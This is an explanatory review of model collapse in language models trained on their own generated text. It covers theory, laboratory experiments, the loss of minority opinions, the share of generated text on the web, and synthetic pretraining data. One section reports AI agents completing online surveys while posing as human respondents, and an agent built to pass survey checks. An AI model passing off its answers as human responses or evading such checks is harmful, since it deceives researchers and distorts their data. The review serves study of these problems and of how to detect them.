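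Marchi and colleagues argue that developers need more human data than the researchers' earlier bound implied, because that bound used straight-line distance. Two distributions spread evenly over different halves of 10,000 options have no overlap, yet the straight-line distance between them is only 0.02. The Fisher-Rao distance, which uses the square roots of the probabilities, is at its maximum in that case. The researchers use it to prove that the shares end up close to the balance point once μ exceeds a threshold.

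The threshold is a guarantee, but a community can do well far below it. For the three-stance forum at temperature 0.5, the threshold is more than 400 human replies per synthetic one, although a ratio of one to one already keeps half of the opponents. For large numbers of options, Marchi and colleagues suggest increasing the ratio a little faster than the number of options to the power of 2.5. With 1,000 options, that means over 30 million human items for each synthetic one, which no developer could supply. The result corrects an overly optimistic calculation, but it is not an estimate of how much real data a corpus needs.

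When several models learn from one another, the amount of real data matters less than which models train on it. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents each model as a point with arrows from the sources it trains on. It defines collapse as an error much larger than the same amount of natural data would give. A model is safe if everything that feeds it, directly or through other models, can be traced back to a stable source, such as real data or a model that no longer changes. A stable source does not protect a model that also learns from another model trained only on its own output, because that model's growing errors keep passing to it. This applies to a developer who mixes several generators for variety, as in the YouTube study, and then retrains them on each other's comments.

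### What the small models leave out

These calculations assume that every generated item goes into the next corpus, or at least has the same chance of doing so, but real developers select which items to keep. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Model Collapse* that training on ever more synthesised data requires verification, meaning some check that removes bad items. In the single-number example, a check that halves the inherited error each round has the same effect as making half of every batch real, because both bring in information from outside the loop. This works where someone can check an answer, as in mathematics or code, but a community's opinions can't be checked this way because no single reply is wrong.

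Selection can speed up the loss. Suppose a curator draws two replies at a time from the forum and keeps the one with the more popular stance. After one round, 84 percent of the kept replies are supportive, 15 percent are unsure and 1 percent are opposed. This is a greater loss than one round at temperature 0.5 causes, even though every remaining reply is authentic.

The calculations also treat learning as exact. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, prove that a simple statistical language model always collapses when trained only on synthetic data, and that adding real data prevents this only if the amount of synthetic data is chosen carefully. They state that their results cover only the error from limited samples. A large neural network also makes errors because it cannot represent the data exactly and because its training stops short of the best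 fit. These errors can repeat in the same direction every round, in which case accumulation does not limit the total error. However, a network that learns patterns across many posts may smooth out chance features of a small sample that a table of shares would copy.

All these models assume a fixed human distribution, but opinions on forums change. Under accumulation, old real posts keep a minority from vanishing, but they also keep opinions from a few years ago in the training data. No theorem covered here establishes how to balance protecting minorities against keeping the data current.

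## Laboratory experiments with repeated training

When researchers ran this loop on real models, they confirmed that discarding the old data does the most harm. They also found damage that resampling a table of stances can't produce, such as invented text and confident wrong answers.

### Nine generations of Wikipedia

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024). They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64. The continuations formed a synthetic corpus the size of the original, which they used to train the next model. They ran this nine-generation chain five times.

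They scored each model by its *perplexity* on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions of the next token are on average as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. Training on generated text added 20 to 28 points to that score. Even the worst of these models predicted Wikipedia text much better than the model without fine-tuning.

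The writing deteriorated more visibly than the score. The team gave each model the same passage about medieval church towers. The first generation trained on synthetic text placed a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires, and the ninth listed jackrabbits by the colour of their tails. Later models produced a narrower range of text, with more of it highly probable under the original model. They also produced some text that the original would almost never have written, because each model had been trained on its predecessor's mistakes as if they were correct.

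In a second version, the team mixed a random 10 percent of the original articles into every round, and performance fell only slightly. The team also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five, so the original articles may not fully explain why the drop was small.

The models wrote with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing words at random, so it favours common wordings much as a very low temperature does. Starting every continuation from a real passage had the opposite effect, because it kept the generated text partly tied to human writing. When the team penalised repeated phrases to rule out repetition as the cause, perplexity doubled.

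### What happens when the old text stays

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested their theory of accumulation on language models with 9 to 126 million parameters, training a new one from scratch in each round. The starting data was TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the "real" data was itself synthetic. The experiment can still compare ways of handling data, but it can't show how well the variety of human writing survives.

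The table gives the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on held-out stories. In the fourth column, each new corpus replaces the old one but is as large as the accumulated data would have been.

| Model and sampling temperature | Round 1 | Round 4, old data kept | Round 4, larger synthetic corpus | Round 4, old data replaced | Round 10, old data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.18 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
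| GPT-2, 9 million parameters, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | – | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | – | 2.23 | – |

Ten rounds of training in which generated text replaced the old data raised perplexity from about 6 to 18 when the text was sampled at temperature 1. At temperature 0.3, perplexity rose to about 19,000, which made the model useless. Keeping the old data alongside the generated text prevented the damage at both temperatures.

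The loss even fell when the old data stayed in the training set, but this doesn't mean that the generated stories were as good as the originals, because a model with more data also takes more training steps. In a test on a fifth of the stories, the loss was 2.56 after one pass over the starting data and 2.28 after generated stories had accumulated until round 4. Three passes over the starting data alone lowered it to 1.99.

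The team also trained an image generator on photographs of celebrities' faces. Here the error rose slowly even when the old photographs stayed in the training set. The generated faces still varied in major ways such as gender, but glasses and accessories disappeared. A forum's minority opinions could disappear in the same way, and a summary that records only whether collapse occurred would not show it.

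Kazdan and colleagues repeated the comparison on larger models, fine-tuning versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on about 12,500 examples of instruction-following. Over ten rounds, the loss on real text rose at every size when new data replaced the old, and stayed stable when new data was added to the old.

They then tried a compromise in which the pool keeps growing but each model trains on a sample of fixed size. Across five kinds of model, including small language models trained on TinyStories, the loss was between the losses in the other two regimes and usually levelled off. In the single-number example from the mathematics, the squared error also levels off with a fixed-size sample, at about three times that of the first model, compared with 1.64 times when every model trains on the whole pool.

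Kazdan and colleagues also found that a little synthetic text lowered the loss when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful. This agrees with the one-round experiments, in which generated examples helped most with rare classes.

When researchers repeatedly fine-tune the same model, each version inherits both a corpus and weights from the one before, and either could cause a decline. In one test, *SIGMA* (2026) removed the inherited weights as a cause by restarting every round from the same base model, for up to 50 generations. The output still lost variety, mildly but steadily. A developer who fine-tunes a fresh copy each time can therefore still lose variety through the corpus.

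### Fluent answers with fewer facts

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, but a model can keep producing fluent sentences after it has lost facts. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*. They trained Gemma 3 1B in each round on 8,000 short Wikipedia passages, of which 25, 50 or 100 percent were synthetic, and tested it on 500 exam questions in history, geography, religion and general facts.

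In these experiments, the model went through three stages over about 14 rounds of training. At first it kept its knowledge, then it gave wrong answers in the correct format and with high confidence, and finally it stopped following instructions. When all the training text was synthetic, accuracy fell early and approached the level of guessing. It fell in the middle rounds when half the text was synthetic, and late when a quarter was.

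One question asked what the warriors and wandering ascetics of ancient India had united against. In the half-synthetic chain, the model gave the correct answer, Brahminic orthodoxy, with 95 percent probability after one round, but gave a wrong answer with 98 percent probability after eleven rounds. The starting model had also been wrong, so this question is only an illustration of the pattern, not proof of it.

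The timing of the decline depended on the prompt. On American history questions, with half the training text synthetic, accuracy collapsed by round 6 when the prompt included worked examples but stayed above chance until about round 8 when the prompt asked for a short answer. A developer who tests with only one kind of prompt could therefore miss a loss of accuracy that another prompt would reveal.

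Keisha and colleagues slowed the decline by training only on passages about religion and testing only on religion. Over 14 rounds, accuracy fell by about 0.05 percentage points per round instead of 0.84. The result is encouraging for a corpus about a single community, but it comes from one small model and 100 questions on one subject.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, found almost no loss of accuracy. They had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions, fine-tuned it on its own answers and repeated this for five rounds. Its accuracy on 600 separate exam questions fell from 57.3 to 56.7 percent. They ran fewer rounds than Keisha did and trained on short answers instead of Wikipedia passages, and either difference could explain the milder result.

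The model's uncertainty about each word of its answers fell by 60 percent over four rounds. But among the 20 percent of exam answers it was most confident in, accuracy dropped from 86.7 to 80 percent.

Sumit and colleagues traced the growing certainty to two ordinary settings. The larger effect came from training on each answer twice, which pulls the model towards that answer rather than its own range of answers. The rest came from *top-p sampling*, which draws only from the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach a cutoff, here 95 percent. When one token alone reaches the cutoff, the model always picks it. This happened at 73 percent of steps at the start and 90 percent after five rounds, because each round made the model more certain and so left more steps with only one token to pick. When the team trained on each answer once and removed the cutoff, the uncertainty stayed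 flat, though they ran that version only once.

If stance is treated as a single choice, a 95 percent cutoff would not affect the opponents on the hypothetical forum, because they make up 10 percent of replies. A group that made up 4 percent of replies would disappear in the first round.

Overconfidence from collapse is largely reversible, although Xie and Hu report that researchers generally consider collapse irreversible. Sumit and colleagues undid most of it by rescaling the model's probabilities with a single temperature, which they could choose without knowing any correct answers. But rescaling can't bring back a stance that has dropped out of the model altogether.

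### Losing a group while its numbers hold

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot argued in *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024) that training on synthetic data amplifies bias. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, cite earlier evidence that repeated training on such data disproportionately harms the representation of minority groups. In their own experiments, which use images and points on a plane, a rare category represents the minority.

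In each round, the researchers trained a model on a small set of fresh real examples mixed with the previous model's output, after adding random noise to some of that output. One series of experiments used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, with bags as the rare category. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, so the category seemed to be preserved. But the share of the most typical bags had fallen to 57 percent of its original level. The noise had changed some pictures of other items enough that the classifier labelled them as bags, and had moved typical bags away from the centre of their category.

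The same could happen to the hypothetical forum if each generator turned some supportive replies into mild criticism and lost the objections that real opponents raise. A count of stances would still show 10 percent opposition, but none of it would come from the real opponents' views.

Zhang and colleagues also wanted to predict when a rare group would fade, without running every chain. They trained many models for only one round and recorded how each model's output depended on the number of rare examples in its training set. They then combined these results to calculate the risk that the group's core would fall below half its original share after six rounds.

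For nine kinds of small model, the forecasts missed the observed risk by 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points on average. For a tenth kind they missed by 16.4 points, because its behaviour changed from one round to the next. The approach could save a developer a great deal of computing, but it requires knowing the group's true share and recognising its typical members. For a community, both require reading what its members wrote.

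### Choosing what the next model learns from

Some researchers try to control what each model learns from new data instead of keeping old data. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) observe in *ForTIFAI* that a model is unusually confident about text it wrote itself. Their *truncated cross-entropy* ignores any training token that the model already gives a probability above 0.9, so training concentrates on less predictable tokens. Parker (2026), in *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, reports that the work appeared in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

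One experiment used Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B over six stages, with a design meant to address criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues that earlier experiments were unrealistic. At each stage, the latest model rewrote all the earlier text and the researchers added a batch of new human text, so the human-written share fell from 100 percent to about a sixth.

The paper's main result is that its new training method lets models tolerate over 2.3 times more synthetic data before they collapse, but this figure counts rounds of rewriting, not the amount of data. The researchers tested whether the model still preferred true continuations of its training text to false ones, and counted a score below 75 percent as failure (guessing gives 50). Ordinary training reached that point between the first and second rewriting, and the new method reached it after the third. The paper's conclusion gives a different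 figure, 1.7.

The benefit is smaller on general tests. On Wikipedia text, the average of Llama's three scores was 1.9 points higher with the new method before any synthetic data was added, and 1.7 points higher at the end. Both versions lost between six and seven points during the repeated training. On a dataset that added common-sense and arithmetic problems, the lead grew from 1.8 to 2.6 points. The method therefore seems to help small models learn, but it slows their forgetting only in some tests. Sumit and colleagues found that it also kept their model from becoming overconfident.

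In *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite, keeping the generated text that the model is most confident about. They prove that this can prevent collapse in the setting they analyse, without an outside checker. When Sumit and colleagues kept the more confident half of each round's answers, the overconfidence got worse, though they ran this test only once.

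A model's confidence can help a developer choose which text to keep when the text has a right answer. In Sumit's starting model, a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 71 percent of the time. For forum replies, confidence only measures how common a reply is. If a developer kept the half of the hypothetical forum's replies with the most probable stance, all of them would be supportive.

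An outside checker works better for text that is either right or wrong, such as programs and proofs. But Sumit and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yi and colleagues in which the early gains from a checker levelled off or reversed unless it was perfectly reliable. To see why the gains level off, suppose that 60 percent of a model's answers are right, 30 percent contain errors that the checker catches, and 10 percent contain errors that it always misses. Filtering raises the share of right answers to 86 percent. Repeating the process can't raise it further, because the checker misses all the remaining errors.

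A checker that tests whether each forum reply is plausible will accept replies from both supporters and opponents, so it won't correct a distorted mix of the two. One that selects the most typical replies will make the mix less varied. Sumit and colleagues also cite Qiao and colleagues, who showed in 2026 that selection can speed up collapse when the selected data are biased, as they would be if a developer chose replies by upvotes.

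A developer can compare a whole batch of generated replies with a batch of real ones. With 100 recent real replies, the developer could discard generated replies until the mix of stances matched, which would bring opposition back to about 10 percent, give or take 3 points. The developer would have to repeat this every round. It also would not restore an objection missing from all the generated opposing replies, just as typical bags disappeared even though the number of bags stayed high.

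Screening a corpus for machine-written text before training also depends on real text. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores a corpus on its variety of vocabulary, its share of rare phrases and how much its predictability differs between three small language models. Computing the score doesn't require access to the generator, but it does require a reference sample of text from before generative models were widely used. The score ranked corpora well by how much synthetic text they contained.

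At the experiment's small scale, contamination caused no measurable loss of accuracy, so the results couldn't show that removing the suspect text helps. Removing more text than was actually synthetic risked harm. For a forum, the reference sample would have to come from old threads, so newer slang and subjects might look suspicious even when people wrote them.

### Where theory and experiment agree

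The language-model results in the table follow the order that the mathematics predicts. Replacement is worst, a larger synthetic corpus is better, and keeping the old data is best. Lower temperature speeds up the damage, as it does on the forum. Sumit's flat result with exact sampling and a single pass matches the prediction that a model sampled at temperature 1 has no systematic drift.

The theory matches other results less well. It predicts that accumulation still leaves a model somewhat worse than the first one, but Gerstgrasser's language models improved, because they had not yet learned everything in the original stories and the extra training steps helped. The theory of chance errors also does not account for the invented text in the *Nature* experiment.

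*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that gradually lowering the share of real data always fails in the long run. Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues lowered the share gradually, but their six stages are too few to test this long-run result. Kazdan and colleagues also let the real share shrink and usually saw the loss level off, probably because their pool kept every earlier corpus, not only the latest.

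### Limits of small models and short chains

Apart from the 50 generations in *SIGMA*, the language-model chains described here ran for 5 to about 14 rounds, and most used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Kazdan's largest had 27 billion, and Sumit's team checked some of its results on a model with 8 billion. Larger models might lose less in each round or might copy errors more faithfully, and these experiments can't show which. In every chain, one kind of model learned from its own output. Web text comes from many models and from people who keep writing, so these chains best represent a team that repeatedly fine-tunes on its own synthetic corpus. In *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs*, Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues call the evidence fragmented because researchers use different tools and measures. They are building a shared test framework.

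For a community corpus, the choice of score matters more than the size of the model. Suppose a model reproduces the hypothetical forum's language perfectly but has the stances of the corpus written at temperature 0.5, with 2.2 percent opposition instead of 10. Its loss on real replies rises by about 0.12 per reply. For a 30-token reply, that raises perplexity from 34 to about 34.1, which is too small a change to notice in a chart of perplexity by generation. None of these experiments ran the loop on forum posts and counted the stances in each round. That would take only a small model, a few thousand real replies and people to label a sample from every generation.

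## Generated text on the web and in the training of released models

In laboratory experiments, researchers know which text a model wrote because they generated it themselves. Generated text on web pages and forums is not labeled, so researchers have to use error-prone detectors to estimate how much of it there is.

### How much new text is generated

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, drew 10,000 English-language pages at random from each of 49 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. A detector called Open Pangram rated each page from 0 (human) to 1 (generated). In July 2026, 10 percent of all pages scored at or above the team's cutoff of 0.2, as did 35 percent of the pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

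The larger figure is based on far fewer pages. Pew Research Center, which ran the study, notes in its methodology that only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, so at most 1,500 of the July pages could count towards it. Dated pages are also not a random sample. The two figures are consistent if about a quarter of the pages in the snapshot were new. If the proportion was higher, undated new pages must contain less generated text than dated new pages.

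Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, sampled newly published websites from the Internet Archive and ran a commercial Pangram detector on the longest paragraph of each. Graphite, a search-marketing company, ran three detectors on new articles. Its sample contained only articles and listicles, as Axios reported in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Businesses can produce such pages cheaply in bulk, which probably explains why Graphite's figure is the highest.

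| Measurement | Texts | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | All pages | Written or substantially edited by AI | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues, July 2026 | Dated pages published since ChatGPT | Written or substantially edited by AI | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues, mid-2025 | New websites | Generated or AI-assisted | 35% |
| Graphite, early 2025 to early 2026 | New articles and listicles | Mostly generated | about 50% |

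Text that mixes human and generated writing also makes these figures less precise. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) notes that people use AI in so many ways that it is hard to say how much of a given text is generated.

None of these samples covers much of what people write to one another. Common Crawl misses most pages behind a login, and the other two samples exclude texts under 100 words.

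Dolezal and colleagues also found that the generated and AI-assisted new sites were 33 percent more similar to one another in meaning than the other new sites were, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Some of this may reflect subject matter, since pages selling products tend to be positive whoever writes them. The team found no significant sign that factual errors rose or that writing styles converged as the generated share grew, but with only 33 monthly samples, it could have missed a moderate trend.

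### How false positives inflate a share

Some detectors learn the differences between human and generated text from labeled examples. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, measure how predictable a text is to a language model, because generated text mostly sticks to likely words. Both kinds flag some human text by mistake. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of human texts and catches a fraction *t* of generated ones, the true share of generated text is

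(share flagged − *f*) ÷ (*t* − *f*).

False positives matter most when generated text is rare. Text from before ChatGPT gives an estimate of the false positive rate, *f*. Open Pangram flagged about 1.07 percent of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, when almost no pages could have been generated. In the first half of 2023 it flagged 1.63 percent. If it catches every generated page, the true share was then about 0.6 percent, and two thirds of the flagged pages were written by people. By early 2026 it flagged 9.35 percent, so on the same assumption the true share was about 8.4 percent and one flagged page in ten was written by a person.

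Detectors also disagree about individual pages. Pew ran a stronger commercial detector on 62,370 of the pages, and the two detectors agreed on 96 percent of them, mostly pages that neither flagged. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged the same number of pages, these figures imply that both flagged only about half of the pages that at least one flagged. The overall share is therefore more reliable than the classification of any one page.

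Forum posts are harder to classify because they are short. Dolezal and colleagues tested Binoculars on texts of 11 to 50 words, the length of a typical social media post. It flagged 96.6 percent of the generated texts and 17.9 percent of the human ones. At these rates, if 5 percent of replies on the hypothetical forum were generated, Binoculars would flag 22 percent of all replies, and nearly four in five of the flagged replies would be human.

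The formula recovers the correct 5 percent only if *f* is exactly right for this forum. If the detector flags only 15 percent of the posts that members write themselves, the formula gives 1.5 percent instead. Estimating the generated share of a particular community's posts therefore requires measuring *f* on that community's old posts.

### Generated posts in forums

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) used strict criteria to avoid most false positives. They collected 38 million comments from 51 subreddits between 2022 and 2024, kept only those of at least 250 tokens, and counted a comment as generated only when Fast-DetectGPT gave it a probability of 0.99 or more. The generated share was small overall, but it peaked at 6.3 percent in r/askscience and 8.5 percent in r/teenagers. It never passed 1.3 percent in r/politics, perhaps because people who come to argue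 want to make their own arguments.

The length limit left out three quarters of the comments, so these figures don't describe ordinary short replies. The team attributes the high share in r/teenagers to early adoption. The data begin in January 2022, so comparing the months before and after ChatGPT's release would help show whether the detector was instead reacting to how teenagers write.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, used a detector of generated text to compare advice forums, such as r/legaladvice, with hobby forums, such as r/knitting, before ChatGPT and in 2024 and 2025. They subtracted the earlier score from the later one, which cancels the detector's false positives if their rate is constant. The share of generated posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice forums than in hobby forums, but comments showed no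 such difference.

This result measures a difference between two kinds of forum, not the amount of generated text in either. If both kinds had gained 20 points of generated text, the method would have given a result of zero. The comparison also would not cancel out changes in who posts, as Ibrahim and Zaki acknowledge.

Wikipedia allows another method, because every past version of an article is public. In *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a model revise old articles and measured how much more often each word appeared. If revision doubles the frequency of "crucial" and the word becomes 1 percent more common across Wikipedia than its earlier trend predicts, about 1 percent of the text has probably passed through a model. Using many such words, they estimated an influence of roughly 1 percent in some subject categories by early 2025. The estimate depends on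 which words are chosen, and people have started to use these words more often themselves, which can inflate it.

Communities can also reduce the share of generated text. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* reports that English Wikipedia now bars contributors from generating articles with AI, and that the German edition voted for a broader ban. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia* reports that the share of its students' contributions flagged as AI-generated rose after ChatGPT's release and has fallen since the organisation began intervening in mid-2025.

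Small Wikipedia editions have fewer people to do this work. Volunteers on four African-language Wikipedias estimated in 2025 that 40 to 60 percent of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. For some languages Wikipedia is the largest source of text online, so a model that learns such a language could plausibly learn a translation program's mistakes. The estimates do not measure how much worse any model became.

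### Survey panels answered with AI

Researchers test synthetic respondents against survey answers, but those answers increasingly come from people who use AI or from AI agents. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), two websites where researchers pay people to answer questions. They flagged respondents who admitted using AI, or who copied text out of the survey and pasted longer text in, which came to 8 percent of 50 respondents on Prolific and 84 percent of 49 on MTurk.

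The flagged answers resembled one another much more closely than the other answers did, even though they were longer (a median of 31 words against 12) and mentioned more themes (a median of four against one). When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 flagged respondents named a scientist, while only one of the other respondents did. Eleven percent of flagged answers included a request to delete the respondent's data, compared with 30 percent of the others.

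Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for agents that complete a whole survey on their own. They selected five tests that agents often failed and people rarely did. These included typing rhythm, instructions in transparent text that only software would read, and questions that are easy for a model but too hard for most people. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4 percent failed at least one test. On seven online platforms, the rate ranged from 6 percent (Prolific) to 41 percent (MTurk). After allowing for false positives, this suggests that agents gave roughly 4 percent of the responses on Prolific and 40 percent on MTurk.

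These respondents changed the survey's result on how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 in the MTurk sample and 0.86 in the in-person sample. Without the flagged responses, the MTurk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

A more reassuring study, funded by Prolific, flagged fewer than 1 percent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, and 16 percent at MTurk, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026). The flagged answers were of poor quality, which suggests they came from older scripted bots. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that could pass survey checks, objected that Prolific has a financial stake and has not let outsiders test its detector.

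Prolific's tool and the tests by Zhang and colleagues check for software acting alone, while Xu and Malkin also count people who paste in a chatbot's answer. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used AI in some of their survey work. That figure covers all their past surveys, so it doesn't mean that a third of the answers to any one survey are generated. MTurk was by far the worst source in all three detection studies.

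Some generated text stays in the data. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers online said they had seen generated answers. Six of the 44 kept those answers without any special treatment.

### What contamination does to a test

A benchmark can rank the wrong model first if it includes generated posts labeled as human. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this problem with translation, where a common score measures overlap with a reference translation. Against the original French references, a model from Facebook scored 87.0 and one from the Helsinki-NLP group scored 88.4. When GPT-4o-mini's translations replaced the references, the scores rose to 96.8 and 89.4, reversing the ranking. If scores rise in proportion to the share of references replaced, the ranking would reverse once about 16 percent were generated.

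Contamination also hides the faults of a synthetic corpus. The corpus written at temperature 0.5 has a total variation distance of 0.18 from the hypothetical forum. If the same generator had written a fifth of the scraped "real" replies, the measured distance would fall to 0.15, although the corpus itself had not improved.

Correcting a synthetic survey with a small real sample has the same weakness. In the earlier example, the developer learned from 500 interviews that the model overestimated support by 7 points. If a fifth of those interviewees were agents that answered as the model does, the measured error would fall to 5.6 points, and the corrected estimate would be 56.4 percent instead of 55.

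To avoid generated text, Ibrahim and Zaki use posts from before ChatGPT as their human baseline, and Tripto and colleagues used YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019. However, current models may have been trained on these older posts, and posts too recent to be in the training data now include generated ones. Researchers can reduce this contamination by collecting posts from long-standing accounts.

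### Screening a corpus before training

A developer who has to use recent text can try to remove the generated part. SynthSentry, the screening tool by Myakala and colleagues described earlier, reached an AUC of 0.81 to 0.97 on text from four small generators (random guessing gets 0.5). Each test used only 12 documents of each kind, so differences between generators may be noise.

Its false positive rate depended heavily on the documents used to set the threshold. The target was to flag 5 percent of clean text. A threshold based on 15 reference documents flagged 21 percent of clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical text, which is naturally repetitive. A threshold based on 100 further documents flagged 4 to 7 percent of the clean text in every category. Most of the clean text was made from templates, not taken from real documents, so the rates for real legal or clinical writing may differ.

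Computing time also limits the method. Three small language models have to read every document, which would take five to ten months for a billion tokens on a single processor core. Myakala and colleagues cut this by about 62 percent by running the models only on borderline parts of the corpus. They had no graphics processor, so they could not test whether faster hardware would make the full version practical.

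Detector errors may also fall unevenly on the members of a community. Ibrahim and Zaki cite evidence that detectors are biased against people writing in a second language. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9 percent of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5 percent of general posts. The gap is small and the detector is obsolete, but a filter with a larger gap would disproportionately remove posts by people whose voices a synthetic corpus already tends to lose.

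### Training on generated text deliberately

Some developers try to keep generated text out of their training data, but others produce it on a large scale for pretraining. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Aneja and colleagues, 2024) gives an unusually detailed breakdown for a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters. Generated text made up 40 percent of its pretraining, rewritten web pages 15 percent, and ordinary web text 15 percent. The rest was code, books and other acquired material. The model went through the generated text about 14 times and the ordinary web text about once.

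Phi-4 outperformed its teacher, GPT-4, on science and mathematics questions, so training on GPT-4's output did not limit it to GPT-4's level. A trial model trained with no web text matched or beat Phi-4's predecessor on tests of reasoning and code, but scored almost 15 points lower on TriviaQA, a test of miscellaneous facts. Rare facts, like rare opinions, are in the tail of the distribution of text.

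The practice has spread since. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes using earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for a training set of 36 trillion. A released model was thus trained partly on text from its predecessors, although most of the data came from elsewhere.

Developers make such text in two ways. They can ask a model to write a textbook chapter or a dialogue from a short instruction, in which case most of the content comes from the model. Or they can ask it to reword a real document, which keeps the facts and the mix of subjects but changes the style. On the hypothetical forum, rewording 1,000 real replies would keep about 100 opponents if the model did not soften their views, while generating replies from scratch at temperature 0.5 would produce about 22.

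In its 2025 report on the model Kimi K2, the Chinese company Moonshot AI described a test of training on rewritten text. An early version trained on ten different rewrites of the source material answered 28.9 percent of short factual questions correctly, compared with 23.8 percent when the original was repeated ten times. The facts were the same, so the varied wording helped the model learn them.

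In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Kang, Ardalani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare rewriting web text with generating textbook-style text from instructions. With large datasets, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds natural web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than natural text alone. Rewritten text alone had no such advantage. The textbook-style text raised the loss on many kinds of real text, especially when there was little data overall. Generators larger than about 8 billion parameters didn't reliably produce better training text.

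The best share of rewritten text settled at about 30 percent, judged by average loss over general web text. But a model can lose most of a minority's views with almost no change in loss, as the forum example in the laboratory experiments showed. Each model also trained on generated text only once, so the ratio can't be used to predict what happens over many rounds.

### Whether released models show collapse

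Released models have kept improving even as generated text has filled the web and developers have added more of their own to training data. This rules out the sudden, general collapse that some early forecasts described. It is weaker evidence against slow losses, because developers changed many other things at the same time.

Developers filter their data, so their models don't train on a random sample of the web. They also keep old text. Common Crawl goes back to 2008, and a developer can add each year's pages to the earlier ones. Experiments found little damage when data accumulated in this way. Much of the recent progress comes from training on problems in mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers. Dolezal and colleagues expect any damage to appear in pretraining, since later stages mostly use freshly produced data. They leave open whether text from many different models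 does as much harm as a model's own output.

Stoltz and colleagues describe the benchmarks used to record the improvement, with questions such as whether a film review is positive, how many metres a runner covers in a week, or whether a quiz contains the word "pangolin" three times. A model can improve on all of them while getting worse at representing how a small community argues. Stoltz and colleagues conclude that social scientists still need to check a model on their own measurement, however well it does on benchmarks.

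A direct test would compare successive base models from one family on community threads absent from their training data. Researchers would need threads written before late 2022 and never put online, such as the archive of a private mailing list, and would count how often each model produced the minority positions. The comparison of Qwen models described earlier comes closest, but the widening gap it found comes from post-training, so it can't show whether generated text in pretraining has done any harm.
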